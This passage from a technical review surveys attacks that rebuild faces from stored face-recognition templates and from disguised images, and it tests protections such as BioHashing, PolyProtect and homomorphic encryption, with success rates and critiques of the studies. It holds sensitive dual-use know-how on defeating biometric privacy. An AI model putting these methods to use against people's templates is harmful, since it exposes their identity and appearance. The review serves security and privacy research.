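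Decoders like NbNet produce small, often blurry pictures, and the attacker has to train a separate decoder for each face recognition model. In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) avoided most of that work by using Arc2Face, a public generator trained on 42 million face images. Arc2Face accepts embeddings from one particular face recognition model, so they trained an adapter, a single linear layer that converts another model's templates into the embeddings Arc2Face expects. The adapter is the linear translation described in the previous section, applied to a generator made for faces.

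Training the adapter took about six seconds on one graphics card once the embeddings of 10,000 photographs were ready. When it was trained on only 500 photographs, 89.3% of the faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) passed ArcFace's own check at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 photographs, 95.7% passed.

Some of the rebuilt faces had the wrong age or ethnicity, and the method struggled with extreme poses and expressions. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues suggest that the embedding may not capture enough detail about such attributes. For ethnicity, the adapter or the generator is a more likely cause, because Öztürk and colleagues' classifiers identified ethnicity from ArcFace embeddings with 90% accuracy.

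*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) refined these approaches by replacing the single linear layer with a small three-layer network and using a different pretrained diffusion generator. The most successful version rebuilds a face in under three seconds. When it was given only half of an embedding's numbers, its pictures still showed the general structure of the face, although fewer passed a face recognition check.

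*LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) returns to a decoder trained from scratch, but splits the face into layers. Separate networks draw the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, another draws the skin, and a final one combines them and adds the rest of the picture. Its results on LFW are the strongest described here, but the evidence that the layers are responsible is doubtful. The paper's four success rates for a version without layers, tested with ArcFace on LFW, are almost identical to those for the full method with ElasticFace on a different dataset, which looks like a copying error.

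### What counts as success

If the model that produced a template accepts the reconstructed face, an attacker could pass that system's check as the person, whatever the picture looks like. If a different model also accepts it, other systems where the person is enrolled are at risk too. If a commercial service matches it to the right person in its gallery, the attacker may learn the person's name. If a human recognises the face, the reconstruction has revealed the person's appearance. Papers often report only one or two of these results, usually the easier ones.

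A reconstruction is easier to match with the photograph that produced the template than with other photographs of the same person. An attacker who wants to find the person elsewhere usually needs a match with those other photographs.

Shen and colleagues tested both on two datasets, LFW and AgeDB. In AgeDB, photographs of the same person may be decades apart. The table gives the share of faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates that four models accepted at an FMR of 1 in 1,000.

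| Model that judges | LFW, source photograph | LFW, other photographs | AgeDB, source photograph | AgeDB, other photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ArcFace | 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.1% | 33.0% |
| ElasticFace | 99.4% | 94.1% | 85.7% | 24.9% |
| FaceNet | 80.7% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 14.3% |
| AdaFace | 86.0% | 74.8% | 45.9% | 8.3% |

The same method can therefore have a success rate of 99.9% or 8.3%. Real photographs taken decades apart are also harder to match, which probably explains part of the drop on AgeDB, but the paper gives no figures for real photographs under the same protocol.

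Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues do report how often each model accepts real photographs, and the comparison is revealing. Faces that they rebuilt from ArcFace templates of LFW passed a model called RepVGG only 52.5% of the time. That looks like a weak attack until one sees that RepVGG accepted only 58.1% of real same-person pairs. The other models followed the same pattern:

| Model that judges (LFW, FMR of 1 in 1,000) | Real same-person pairs | Faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates |
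|---|---:|---:|
| ElasticFace | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| Swin | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| HRNet | 78.4% | 76.2% |
| AttentionNet | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| RepVGG | 58.1% | 52.5% |

On LFW, a rebuilt face did nearly as well as a second real photograph. This comparison may overstate how well the reconstructions work, because the attack starts from the enrolled template, whereas the real pairs consist of two different photographs. The gap was larger on AgeDB, where four of the five models accepted about 75% to 81% of the rebuilt faces and HRNet accepted 68%, compared with 94% to 98% of real pairs.

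In the same paper's tests on LFW, the adapter fooled face recognition models more often than the older NbNet did. The best version of NbNet fooled ArcFace 61.7% of the time and ElasticFace, which had not produced the templates, 34.4% of the time. The adapter fooled them 95.7% and 92.4% of the time, respectively.

Han and colleagues' results vary just as widely depending on the model used to check the faces. They rebuilt 1,000 faces from the celebrity collection CelebA-HQ, using templates from two ordinary face recognition models. At a lenient FMR of 1 in 100, the pass rate for their best version ranged from 58% with GhostFaceNet to 99% with MobileFace. On 500 smaller pictures from LFW, the range was 45% to 88%. As a control, they gave the generator untranslated templates, which produced faces that had little to do with the target, and an average of 6% to 8% of these still passed at the same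 FMR.

These thresholds are looser than those of most deployed systems, so an attacker might still not find the right person in a large gallery using a reconstruction that passes the test in the tables.

### Searching commercial services

In 2022, Wenger and colleagues tested how often a commercial face recognition service could identify a rebuilt face. Most earlier studies had matched faces using the same model they inverted. Others had measured how closely the rebuilt picture resembled the original, a comparison an attacker can't make without already knowing who the person is.

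They tested four methods: NbNet, two other trained networks called Vec2Face and Naive, and the search from *Darker than Black-Box*, which they called Eigenfaces. This search adds soft blobs to a picture and keeps those that bring its embedding closer to the target. The templates came from a ResNet-50 model trained with ArcFace's objective.

The researchers first searched galleries on their own computers, using that model and a second one with a different network design. They counted a search as successful if the right person appeared anywhere in the list of candidates. Eigenfaces succeeded at least 80% of the time, whether the gallery held 50 people or 5,000. The next best method, Vec2Face, succeeded up to 40% of the time, but only in galleries of fewer than 50 people. For the three trained networks, the list left out the right person in more than 90% of searches.

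They then enrolled 5,000 people, including everyone whose face they had rebuilt, in each of two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Rekognition. They searched with the rebuilt faces and asked for up to five candidates each time. Under 5% of searches found the right person with Eigenfaces, and 1% or fewer did with the other methods. Depending on the method and service, up to 85% of searches returned only wrong people, and some returned nobody.

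The drop is large, but the local test was easier than it looks. One of the two local models had produced the templates, and the other had learned from the same photographs with the same objective. Eigenfaces could therefore exploit quirks shared by those two models but not by the commercial ones. The local searches also allowed longer candidate lists, with 25 entries in the tests that varied the gallery's size.

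On Rekognition, 77% of the false matches for Eigenfaces pointed to the same person, and on Azure, 99% of those for Naive did. Wenger and colleagues suspect that each method leaves similar artefacts in all its pictures, and that the services match these artefacts. An attacker who trusted such results would repeatedly identify the same wrong person, whose photographs happened to resemble the artefacts.

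### Recognition by people

When a search returns five candidates, the attacker must still choose among them. Wenger and colleagues therefore recruited 200 people online and showed each one 20 rebuilt faces, five from each method. Each face appeared beside the five best matches from the local models, and participants marked which of them, if any, showed the same person. Participants identified 50% of the matches on average, compared with 20% for random guessing, and did best with Eigenfaces.

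According to the paper's abstract, people and services re-identified faces at up to four times the rate of random guessing. That factor comes from the upper quartile of results for Eigenfaces, 85%; the average is two and a half times the rate of guessing. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They expressed some confidence in 92% of answers for NbNet and 94% for Vec2Face, but in only 85% for Eigenfaces, where they were right more often. Wenger and colleagues think the cleaner pictures from NbNet and Vec2Face made people more confident.

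Shen and colleagues ran a similar survey on their layer-based method in 2026. In 156 valid responses, people picked the right original for a rebuilt face from four photographs 91.79% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But the three wrong photographs were chosen at random from LFW, so participants could often have ruled them out by sex, age or hair. Wenger and colleagues' participants had a much harder task because they chose between faces that software had rated as similar. The two studies don't show how much of the difference in results comes from better reconstructions.

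Both surveys asked people to match unfamiliar faces side by side. Neither tested whether someone would recognise a friend or colleague from a reconstruction alone, which may be the more disturbing possibility for the person whose face is reconstructed.

### Why a low success rate did not reassure the researchers

Wenger and colleagues concluded that face embeddings should count as personally identifiable information, even though the commercial services found the right person in fewer than one search in 20. They argued that any success above a negligible level refutes the claim that embeddings are secure, and that people could pick out the right match once it appeared in a list. They also expected reconstruction methods to improve.

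A random list of five people out of 5,000 includes the right one 0.1% of the time, so a rate of a few per cent is dozens of times better than chance. The attack would still be frustrating in practice, because the few correct names would be mixed in with many more wrong ones. But a thief with a million templates could discard most of them and still have enough left to use.

Their conclusion also has a firmer basis than reconstruction, since anyone with the right model can compare a face template directly with named photographs.

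### Newer attacks on commercial services

*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) shows that a commercial service can reliably accept reconstructed faces. As in the 2024 attack from *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, the attacker estimates the target's embedding from the service's confidence scores for 100 other faces, then rebuilds a face from the estimate. This requires no stolen template or photograph of the target. On LFW, Amazon Rekognition accepted 92.8% of the reconstructed faces at a confidence threshold of 99, the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The 2024 attack reached 13.9% at the lower threshold of 90.

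Several open-source models also accepted the newer attack's faces between 33% and 89% of the time at an FMR of 1 in a million. When Kim and colleagues analysed the 2024 attack at the same FMR, only about 0.2% of its faces passed. The average cosine similarity between target and reconstruction was 0.33. It rose to 0.46 when they gave the attacker the target model, and to 0.53 when they also assumed perfect reconstruction from the estimated embedding. So image generation caused only part of the loss of similarity, and much of the rest came from differences between the attacker's model and the target model.

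This result shows that commercial services are not naturally resistant to rebuilt faces. But it doesn't directly replace Wenger and colleagues' figure of under 5%, because Kim and colleagues used Rekognition's own scores to guide their attack, whereas Wenger and colleagues had only a template from an unrelated model. The newer test also compared a rebuilt face with one known account instead of searching among 5,000 people, so a successful attacker can impersonate someone but doesn't learn a name.

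Han and colleagues also submitted reconstructions to a commercial service, Face++, but they show only confidence scores for sample pictures and no overall success rate. Neither study repeats the 2022 search, so the figure of under 5% describes methods that are several years old. Current methods would probably do better, because they transfer between public models far more often than NbNet, which was among the methods that found 1% or fewer of the people on the commercial services. No one has measured how much better they would do in a commercial gallery.

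### Templates from an unknown model

Nearly all these attacks assume that the attacker can query the model that produced the stolen templates, but an attacker may not know which model that was. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing reconstruction networks then produce the wrong person's face, and proposes one network for all templates.

One group of researchers sorts face recognition models into five types by the shape of their embeddings. ArcFace's lie on a sphere, for example, while AdaFace's form a cone because clearer photographs produce longer vectors. For one model of each type, they train a separate network to rebuild faces from embeddings. They also train a classifier that estimates which type a new embedding resembles and weights the five networks' outputs accordingly. On embeddings from seven models not used in training, including AdaFace, they report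 an average improvement of 40% in the true match rate over earlier methods.

If this result holds up, keeping a model secret would protect templates less than it seems to. But the result is hard to reconcile with the translation experiments. Those relied on photographs that both models had embedded, and the shape of a sphere alone doesn't reveal how it has been rotated. The seven test models may have had something else in common with the training models, such as the same starting weights. Until other researchers repeat the experiment with independently trained models, the result is weak evidence that a thief could rebuild faces from a company's secret format.

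### General-purpose models

The attacks described so far target face recognition models, whose embeddings mainly encode identity. George and colleagues tried four methods on ArcFace and on four general-purpose models. One, DiffMI, refines faces from a diffusion generator, and another, ALSUV, searches the inputs of a different generator. Vec2Face, unrelated to the network of the same name that Wenger and colleagues tested, generates faces directly from embeddings. Bob, the 2024 score-based attack, compares the target with 99 probe faces and decodes the result with NbNet.

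They counted a reconstruction as successful if a face recognition model matched it to the original photograph, and averaged the results for ArcFace and AdaFace as judges. For ArcFace embeddings, success ranged from 67% to 100%, depending on the method. For the general-purpose models, DiffMI succeeded at or near 0% of the time, and the other three did little better:

| Embedding | Bob | Vec2Face | ALSUV |
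|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 6.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| DINOv2 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| DINOv3 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| SSCD | 9.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The acceptance threshold was very loose. George and colleagues set it where false matches and misses were equally common, at a cosine of 0.1051 for ArcFace and 0.1111 for AdaFace. In Bhatta and colleagues' work, a model trained with ArcFace's objective needed a threshold of 0.38 for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Scores from different copies of a model are on different scales, but the gap is wide enough to show that the 67% to 100% for ArcFace would be lower at a realistic threshold. ArcFace also seems to have been one of the models used to score reconstructions from its own embeddings.

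Reconstruction from the general-purpose models' embeddings mostly failed even at a loose threshold, which makes the negative result more convincing. Some of the successes may be accidental. George and colleagues don't report how often an unrelated generated face would pass, but in Han and colleagues' control, 6% to 8% did at an FMR of 1 in 100. The samples were also small, with 200 targets for most tests and 100 for ALSUV, so CLIP's 7% with ALSUV is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%.

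A fairer objection is that the attacks were designed for face recognition models. The Bob attack relies on the target model placing faces at roughly the same distances from one another as ArcFace does. This is a reasonable assumption for another face recognition model but not for CLIP, whose embeddings also contain information about the clothes and the room. George and colleagues used ArcFace's geometry and decoder for every target, so Bob's failure on CLIP is better evidence of the attack's limits than of CLIP's resistance to attack. Vec2Face provides better evidence because they trained a new version for each general-purpose model, and it still reached only 3% to 5%.

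George and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the generator and on the attacker's budget, and that "negative results are not proofs of privacy". Face templates show the risk of relying on such results, since they would have seemed fairly safe in 2022 judging by NbNet's results on Azure and Rekognition. CLIP embeddings contain enough identity information to match some people's photographs, so a better attack might recover a likeness from them. DINOv2 embeddings appear to contain much less, so a faithful likeness may be impossible with any method.

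## Tests of protected and encrypted face templates

An operator that stores plain ArcFace templates has to assume that a thief with the same model can rebuild the faces from them. Template protection replaces each stored template with a transformed or encrypted version that the system can still match. The ISO/IEC 24745 standard requires protected templates to be irreversible, unlinkable across systems and renewable after a leak.

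In *Breaking Template Protection*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also list the requirement that recognition stay accurate. Without it, irreversibility and unlinkability would be trivial to achieve. If a bank stored the number 7 as every customer's template, nobody could reverse or link the templates, but the bank couldn't recognise anyone.

Whether a method meets the requirements depends on what the attacker has. Most methods use a secret key, and a thief may copy the database alone or get the key as well. A related standard, ISO/IEC 30136, defines test scenarios for attackers with different levels of knowledge. In the harshest, full disclosure, the attacker knows the algorithm and all its secrets. An outsider who can send enough queries may need neither the database nor the key. Rahimi and colleagues recovered protected templates from accept/reject answers alone, then turned them into faces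 that passed more than 98% of the time.

### BioHashing

BioHashing, first proposed in 2004 for fingerprints, uses the key to generate a set of random directions. The system measures how far the embedding extends along each direction and stores a 1 if the result is positive and a 0 if it is negative. It compares two faces by counting the bits that differ.

Suppose Alice's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and her key gives the directions (1, −1) and (1, 1). The measurements are 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the bank stores the bits 01. A new photograph of her gives (0.55, 0.84), which produces the same bits. If the bits leak, the bank gives her a new key. If the new key gives the directions (2, −1) and (1, 2), her original embedding produces 11.

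Every match requires the key, so it must be stored on the customer's phone or card, or on the operator's server. A thief who has only the bits learns almost nothing, because the directions could be anything. If the thief also has the key, they can estimate Alice's embedding by subtracting the direction whose bit is 0 and adding the one whose bit is 1. In the example, this gives (−1, 1) + (1, 1) = (0, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to her embedding.

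The estimate doesn't get worse with longer embeddings. With 512 random directions at right angles to one another, the same sum gives a cosine of about 0.8 on average. This is well above the threshold of 0.24 that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel report for ArcFace at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Thresholding discards a lot of detail, but far too little to protect a template whose key has leaked.

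Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, of the Idiap Research Institute, tested the full-disclosure case by training a network to draw faces directly from protected templates. They also tested MLP-Hash, which passes the embedding through a neural network with random weights before turning it into bits. The table shows how often ArcFace accepted faces rebuilt from protected ArcFace templates, at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. For the last column, the attacker decrypted the templates with a stolen key, which is almost the same as attacking unprotected ones.

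| Photographs | BioHashing | MLP-Hash | Decrypted templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MOBIO (mobile recordings) | 99.5% | 78.6% | 100.0% |
| LFW | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.9% |
| AgeDB | 62.5% | 36.4% | 82.4% |

MLP-Hash gave the best protection, but it still failed for more than a third of the people in AgeDB and more than three quarters of those in the other two collections. The test favours the attacker, because the model that produced the template was also used to judge the result.

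The researchers note that their network works for only one key, so if every customer has a different key, the attacker has to train a new network for each victim. The attacker could probably avoid this by first estimating the embedding from the bits, as in the example, and then giving the estimate to a decoder made for ordinary templates.

### PolyProtect

PolyProtect replaces groups of numbers in the embedding with the values of a polynomial. The key consists of coefficients c and exponents e, which normally differ for each person. With groups of five, the first number of the protected template is

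$$p_1=c_1v_1^{e_1}+c_2v_2^{e_2}+\dots+c_5v_5^{e_5}$$

where v₁ to v₅ are the first five numbers of the embedding. The exponents are 1 to 5 in random order, and the coefficients are whole numbers between −50 and 50.

A smaller example uses the embedding (0.1, −0.2, 0.4, 0.3), groups of two, coefficients 10 and 20, and exponents 1 and 2. The first group gives 10 × 0.1 + 20 × (−0.2)² = 1.8 and the second gives 10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.3² = 5.8, so the protected template is (1.8, 5.8). Even a thief who knows the key can't be sure of the original embedding, because a first group of (0.18, 0) would also give 1.8.

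Neighbouring groups can overlap, which preserves more information and makes matching more accurate. An embedding of 512 numbers shrinks to 103 with no overlap and to 255 if neighbouring groups share three numbers. In both cases the thief has fewer equations than unknowns and so cannot calculate the exact embedding. PolyProtect's designers had used this argument to show that the method is irreversible in theory.

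However, an attacker needs only a close approximation. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) tested an attacker who knows the key and searches for an embedding that produces the stolen template. Earlier tests minimized the straight-line distance between the stolen template and the one produced by the candidate embedding. Minimizing the angle between them instead made the attack much more successful.

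An inversion counted as successful if the recovered embedding would match the original in an unprotected system. With random keys and a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, between 68.5% and 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the overlap, the model and the photographs. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, between 10.5% and 99.6% succeeded.

The size of the numbers probably explains why random keys fail. A typical entry in an embedding of 512 numbers is about 0.04, and its square is 0.0016. The unsquared entry therefore dominates the sum unless its coefficient is very small, and each equation nearly reveals one number. A thief who knows 103 of the 512 numbers and sets the rest to zero gets a vector whose cosine with the original is about √(103/512) = 0.45.

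Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues therefore propose testing each key before using it. Their program draws a random key, attacks the resulting template, and discards the key if the attack would succeed even at a very loose FMR of 1 in 5. It repeats this until a key passes. With keys selected this way, at most 4.4% of attempts succeeded at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, and at most 0.9% at 1 in 10,000.

Selecting keys makes matching less accurate. With the recommended overlap of three and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, one model missed 0.1% of same-person pairs of studio photographs with random keys and 3.0% with selected ones. For infrared pictures of drivers in cars, the model missed 1.9% with random keys and 10.4% with selected ones. On average, the program rejected more than 440 keys per person before finding a suitable one, which took 25 to 30 minutes.

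These accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high. In the tests, templates of different people had different keys, which made them easier to tell apart. A system that applies Alice's key to anyone who claims to be Alice would not have this advantage.

The low inversion rates show that the selected keys resist the same search the researchers used to select them. A better search or a trained network might invert more templates, as the change from distance to angle did. The rates are also per attempt, and the researchers made ten attempts on each template, so the share of people exposed at least once could be higher.

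Someone who steals both a template and its key may not need to invert the template, because they can search named photographs for a match, as they could with any other transformed template.

### One key for everybody

The PolyProtect researchers are designing a system for distributing humanitarian aid, which has to detect people who enrol twice. Personal keys make this nearly impossible, because two templates of the same face look unrelated if they have different keys. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) tested this in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* and found that around 90% of same-person pairs failed to match when every photograph had its own key.

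A single key for everybody solves this problem, but a random one offered little protection. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, 91% to 100% of inversion attempts succeeded. When the researchers reused keys that the program had selected for individuals, the rate fell to between 0.5% and 3.4%. Keys selected on lists of random numbers, without any face data, lowered it slightly further, to between 0.1% and 1.1%. An agency could therefore prepare good keys in advance and avoid the half-hour wait at enrolment. The good keys had a very small coefficient for the unsquared entry and a large one for the squared entry, which hides whether the entry was positive or negative.

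When all the templates in a system share a key, they can be linked to one another by design. Anyone who steals the key can compare one photograph with every template in the database, and two agencies that use the same key can link their records. Each agency therefore needs its own key and has to guard it well.

The aid project chose PolyProtect over encryption partly because the researchers couldn't guarantee that a decryption key would be stored safely in the field. PolyProtect with selected keys is the better choice if the key is likely to leak, although someone could still search the templates using named photographs.

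### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Ordinary encryption protects a stored template, but the system has to decrypt it for every comparison. Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate on the encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

Suppose Alice's template is (3, 4) and a new photograph gives (4, 3). The server holds the encrypted numbers E(3) and E(4), but not the secret key. It adds four copies of E(3), which gives E(12), and three copies of E(4), which also gives E(12). Adding the two results gives E(24). Whoever has the key decrypts this to 24 and divides it by the product of the two lengths, 5 × 5, to get a cosine of 0.96.

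The Paillier scheme makes such additions possible by putting each number in an exponent. Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds their exponents, as in 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷, so the result is an encryption of their sum. The scheme also mixes in randomness, so encrypting the same number twice gives two results that look unrelated.

The main drawback of homomorphic encryption has been speed. In *Secure and Scalable Face Retrieval via Cancelable Product Quantization*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it too slow for real-time use on its own, so they first narrow the search with a faster keyed index, then rank the remaining candidates under encryption.

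*IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) made encrypted search fast enough to cover a whole gallery by simplifying the templates. It replaces the 341 entries of a 512-number embedding that are largest in absolute value with 1 or −1, depending on their sign, and sets the rest to 0. If it kept three of four entries, (0.5, −0.1, 0.7, −0.5) would become (1, 0, 1, −1). Computing a score then takes only additions and subtractions, which require much less computation than multiplications on encrypted data. IDFace also packs several templates into one encrypted number, much as 7,012 can hold the scores 7 and 12.

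The table compares searches of a million templates on a desktop processor. HERS and MFBR-ID are earlier encrypted methods. The fast version of IDFace keeps only the 63 largest entries of the query.

| Method | Search time | Storage |
|---|---:|---:|
| No encryption | 0.063 s | 2 GB |
| HERS | 48.9 s | 16.5 GB |
| MFBR-ID | 0.545 s | 132.1 GB |
| IDFace, standard | 0.753 s | 6.6 GB |
| IDFace, fast | 0.126 s | 4.1 GB |

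Encryption reduced accuracy only slightly. On IJB-C at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the true match rate (TMR) was 98.4% without encryption, 98.3% with the standard version and 97.8% with the fast one. In searches that limited false alarms to 1 in 100, the system found 96.4% of enrolled people without encryption and 95.2% with the fast version. The title of *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026) indicates that developers have since aimed to search much larger databases.

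### Who holds the decryption key

IDFace divides the work between two servers. The local server stores the encrypted templates and receives the embedding of each new photograph. It computes the encrypted scores and sends them to a key server, which holds the secret key. The key server decrypts the scores and returns the position of the best match if its score exceeds the threshold.

A thief who copies the local server's database gets numbers that nobody without the key can distinguish from random ones. Irreversibility and unlinkability therefore depend on the security of the encryption, not on the failure of the attacks researchers have tried. None of the other methods tested here offers as strong a guarantee against this kind of theft.

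The guarantee disappears if the key leaks, and one key normally protects everyone's templates. IDFace's simplified templates would then offer little protection, because they stay close to the original embeddings. If the entries of an embedding follow a bell curve, the simplified version, which uses only 1, 0 and −1, has a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with the original. The last column of the Idiap table shows how well a thief could rebuild faces from decrypted templates.

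Even without the key, an intruder on the local server could use hidden software to record a template of everyone who walks up to the camera, because new embeddings arrive unencrypted. The enrolled templates would stay secret. Kim and colleagues chose this design to protect stored templates at places like airports, and they consider encrypting the new embeddings excessive for that purpose. Some of the slower methods they compared can encrypt these embeddings, which matters more if an outside company does the matching.

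### Attempts to hide age, sex and ethnicity

An operator may want templates that identify people without revealing their traits. One method, PE-MIU, cuts the embedding into blocks and shuffles them, so that (1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6) might become (5, 6 | 1, 2 | 3, 4). The random seed that sets the order acts as a secret, although the method doesn't give each user a key.

Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023), in *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*, tested PE-MIU against an attacker who doesn't know the seed. They gave shuffled ArcFace templates to a reconstruction network trained on unshuffled ones. With blocks of 16 numbers, only 0.1% of the rebuilt faces passed at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, and classifiers predicted the person's sex no better than chance. With blocks of 128 numbers, 19.2% passed. A template then has only four blocks, which can be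 arranged in 24 orders, so an attacker could try them all. If the seed leaks, the attacker can put the blocks back in order, and the researchers expect reconstruction to succeed almost every time.

This attacker was not trained on shuffled templates. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* reports tests in which researchers at Michigan State University and the University at Buffalo did train classifiers on them. The classifiers identified sex with 84% accuracy on one collection and 72% on another. Shuffling evidently hinders tools made for ordinary templates but does not remove the information about sex.

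The same researchers compared noise, PolyProtect and encryption. The table gives their results for ArcFace templates from the Chicago Face Database, which has 597 people. Compression reduces the embedding from 512 numbers to 64.

| Protection | Person identified | Sex | Age band | Ethnicity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85.1% | 95.3% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| Noise | 0.2% | 51.2% | 58.7% | 77.8% |
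| PolyProtect | 85.0% | 95.1% | 94.0% | 91.6% |
| Compression and PolyProtect | 84.3% | 90.0% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| Compression and encryption | 84.4% | 50.0% | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| All three | 84.3% | 49.5% | 27.8% | 24.0% |

The noise destroyed the templates, and the system recognised practically nobody. Picking one of the 597 people at random would be right 0.17% of the time. The researchers found that their method hid traits best when the differential privacy parameter ε was 0.1 or less. At 0.1, it adds noise averaging 20 in size to each entry, about 450 times the size of a typical entry. The differential privacy bound alone rules out useful recognition at such a small ε.

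The figures for noise are also hard to interpret. The classifier predicted ethnicity with 77.8% accuracy, which suggests a serious leak, but it scored 0.51 on another measure in the same paper, for which 0.5 means guessing. The paper lists noise among the methods that leak traits. The second result is more plausible, given how large the noise was.

PolyProtect barely concealed traits, although the size of the leak is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives different figures for the same templates, 74.1% for sex, 81.7% for age and 58.3% for ethnicity, without explaining the difference. The same people also probably appear in the training and test photographs. Since PolyProtect gives each person a different key, a classifier could learn to recognise the key's effect on the template and return the traits it learned for that person.

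The encryption results add little evidence. Classifiers trained on the text characters of the encrypted templates failed, but those characters should look random to anyone without the key, so the failure confirms that the encryption worked as expected. An operator who sees unencrypted embeddings when customers arrive can still infer their traits.

### Combining protections

One proposal combines all three methods by compressing the embedding, encrypting it, and applying PolyProtect to the encrypted numbers. If the encryption key leaks, an attacker still has to get past PolyProtect.

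The second layer would help against reconstruction if the operator kept PolyProtect's keys elsewhere. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues showed that random keys would offer little protection if the thief found them too. Either way, the second layer wouldn't hide traits such as sex, which classifiers identified from unencrypted, compressed PolyProtect templates 90% of the time.

The combination is also slow. Comparing two encrypted templates took about 9.5 seconds at full length and 1.1 seconds after compression. That may be acceptable for a single login, but a million comparisons done one after another would take more than 12 days, even with compression. IDFace makes a million comparisons in under a second because it processes many templates at once and avoids the slow operations.

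### Recognition from disguised images

Privacy-preserving face recognition treats the recipient of a customer's photograph, such as a bank, as a possible attacker. The customer's phone disguises the photograph before sending it, so that people can't see a face in it but a specially trained model can still recognise the customer.

Many of these methods separate shading from fine detail. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness 98, 102, 150 and 154. The averages of the two pairs, 100 and 152, describe the shading. The differences from those averages, −2, +2, −2 and +2, describe the detail. Without the shading, the picture is an almost uniform grey. PartialFace removes the shading and shuffles the rest. MinusFace has a network redraw the face, subtracts the redrawn picture from the original and shuffles what remains. DecoyFace mixes in another person's face so that anyone who tries to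 restore the picture sees the wrong person.

None of the three methods uses a secret key held by the customer. They may make random choices for each picture, but anyone who can run the software can disguise as many public photographs as they like and study the results.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *FaceLinkGen*, exploit this with two copies of ArcFace. The first copy, t, stays fixed and embeds the original photograph x. The second, s, receives the disguised version P(x), and training adjusts it to produce the same embedding by minimising

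$$L=1-\cos\big(s(P(x)),\,t(x)\big)$$

After training, the second copy turns a stranger's disguised picture into an ordinary ArcFace embedding. Arc2Face, the public face generator, then draws the person.

The researchers trained on 30,000 people and tested on 2,000 others. They also retested the attack from earlier studies, a network trained to restore the original pixels. The first three rows of the table give the share of rebuilt faces that the commercial service Face++ matched to the original photograph at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. The last row gives Amazon's acceptance rate for a different photograph of the person.

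| Attack | MinusFace | PartialFace | DecoyFace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pixel restoration, earlier training method | 0.0% | 0.8% | not tested |
| Pixel restoration, better training | 99.8% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| FaceLinkGen | 98.0% | 99.4% | 81.0% |
| FaceLinkGen, different photograph | 78.4% | 89.0% | 41.9% |

The first two rows show that MinusFace and PartialFace had seemed secure because researchers had attacked them with a badly trained network. Guo and colleagues changed how the network adjusts its weights and added a standard normalisation step, and the reconstructed faces became clear.

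For comparison with the last row, when the researchers generated faces from embeddings of undisguised photographs, Amazon matched 92.6% of them to a different photograph. PartialFace therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by less than four percentage points. DecoyFace gave a real but limited benefit, roughly halving the rate.

The DecoyFace result is somewhat less certain than the others. Its developers had not released their code, so Guo and colleagues reimplemented the method from its published description. Their version's main measurements were close to the originals. On 200 computer-generated faces, Amazon accepted 41.5% of the faces reconstructed from DecoyFace, compared with 74.9% for real people. For the other two methods, the rate stayed above 98%.

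Against MinusFace, an attacker with photographs of about 2,000 people, rather than 30,000, could nearly reach full success, so a limit on queries would have to be strict to help. Guo and colleagues instead recommend adding a secret key to the disguise or using homomorphic encryption. A key stops the bank from producing training examples only if the key stays on the customer's device and the bank can't run the disguise with it in some other way.

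### Why looking different is not enough

Developers of image disguises often judge them by how little the disguised picture, or an attempt to restore it, resembles the original. This can make a weak disguise look strong. A photographic negative, for example, replaces a brightness of v with 255 − v. Because nearly every pixel changes, it would score as a strong disguise on a measure based on pixel differences, yet anyone can undo it in one step.

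The measure can also miss a successful attack. A second photograph of Alice, taken from another angle, has different pixels throughout but still shows what she looks like. Similarly, FaceLinkGen produces a new picture of the person instead of restoring the original. With DecoyFace, the restored picture shows a completely different person, but the disguised data still contain enough information to draw the right person.

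Guo and colleagues used commercial matching services instead of human judges, so they didn't show how often a person would recognise the rebuilt faces. Their comparison with undisguised photographs is still a much better test than visual resemblance, because it measures how much the disguise hinders an attacker. They made the same comparison for sex and age. Classifiers working directly from the disguised data identified sex with 89% to 93% accuracy, compared with 94% for the original photographs, and estimated age with an average error of about five to six years, compared with 4.4.

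## Tests of removing faces or identity from images, training data and embeddings

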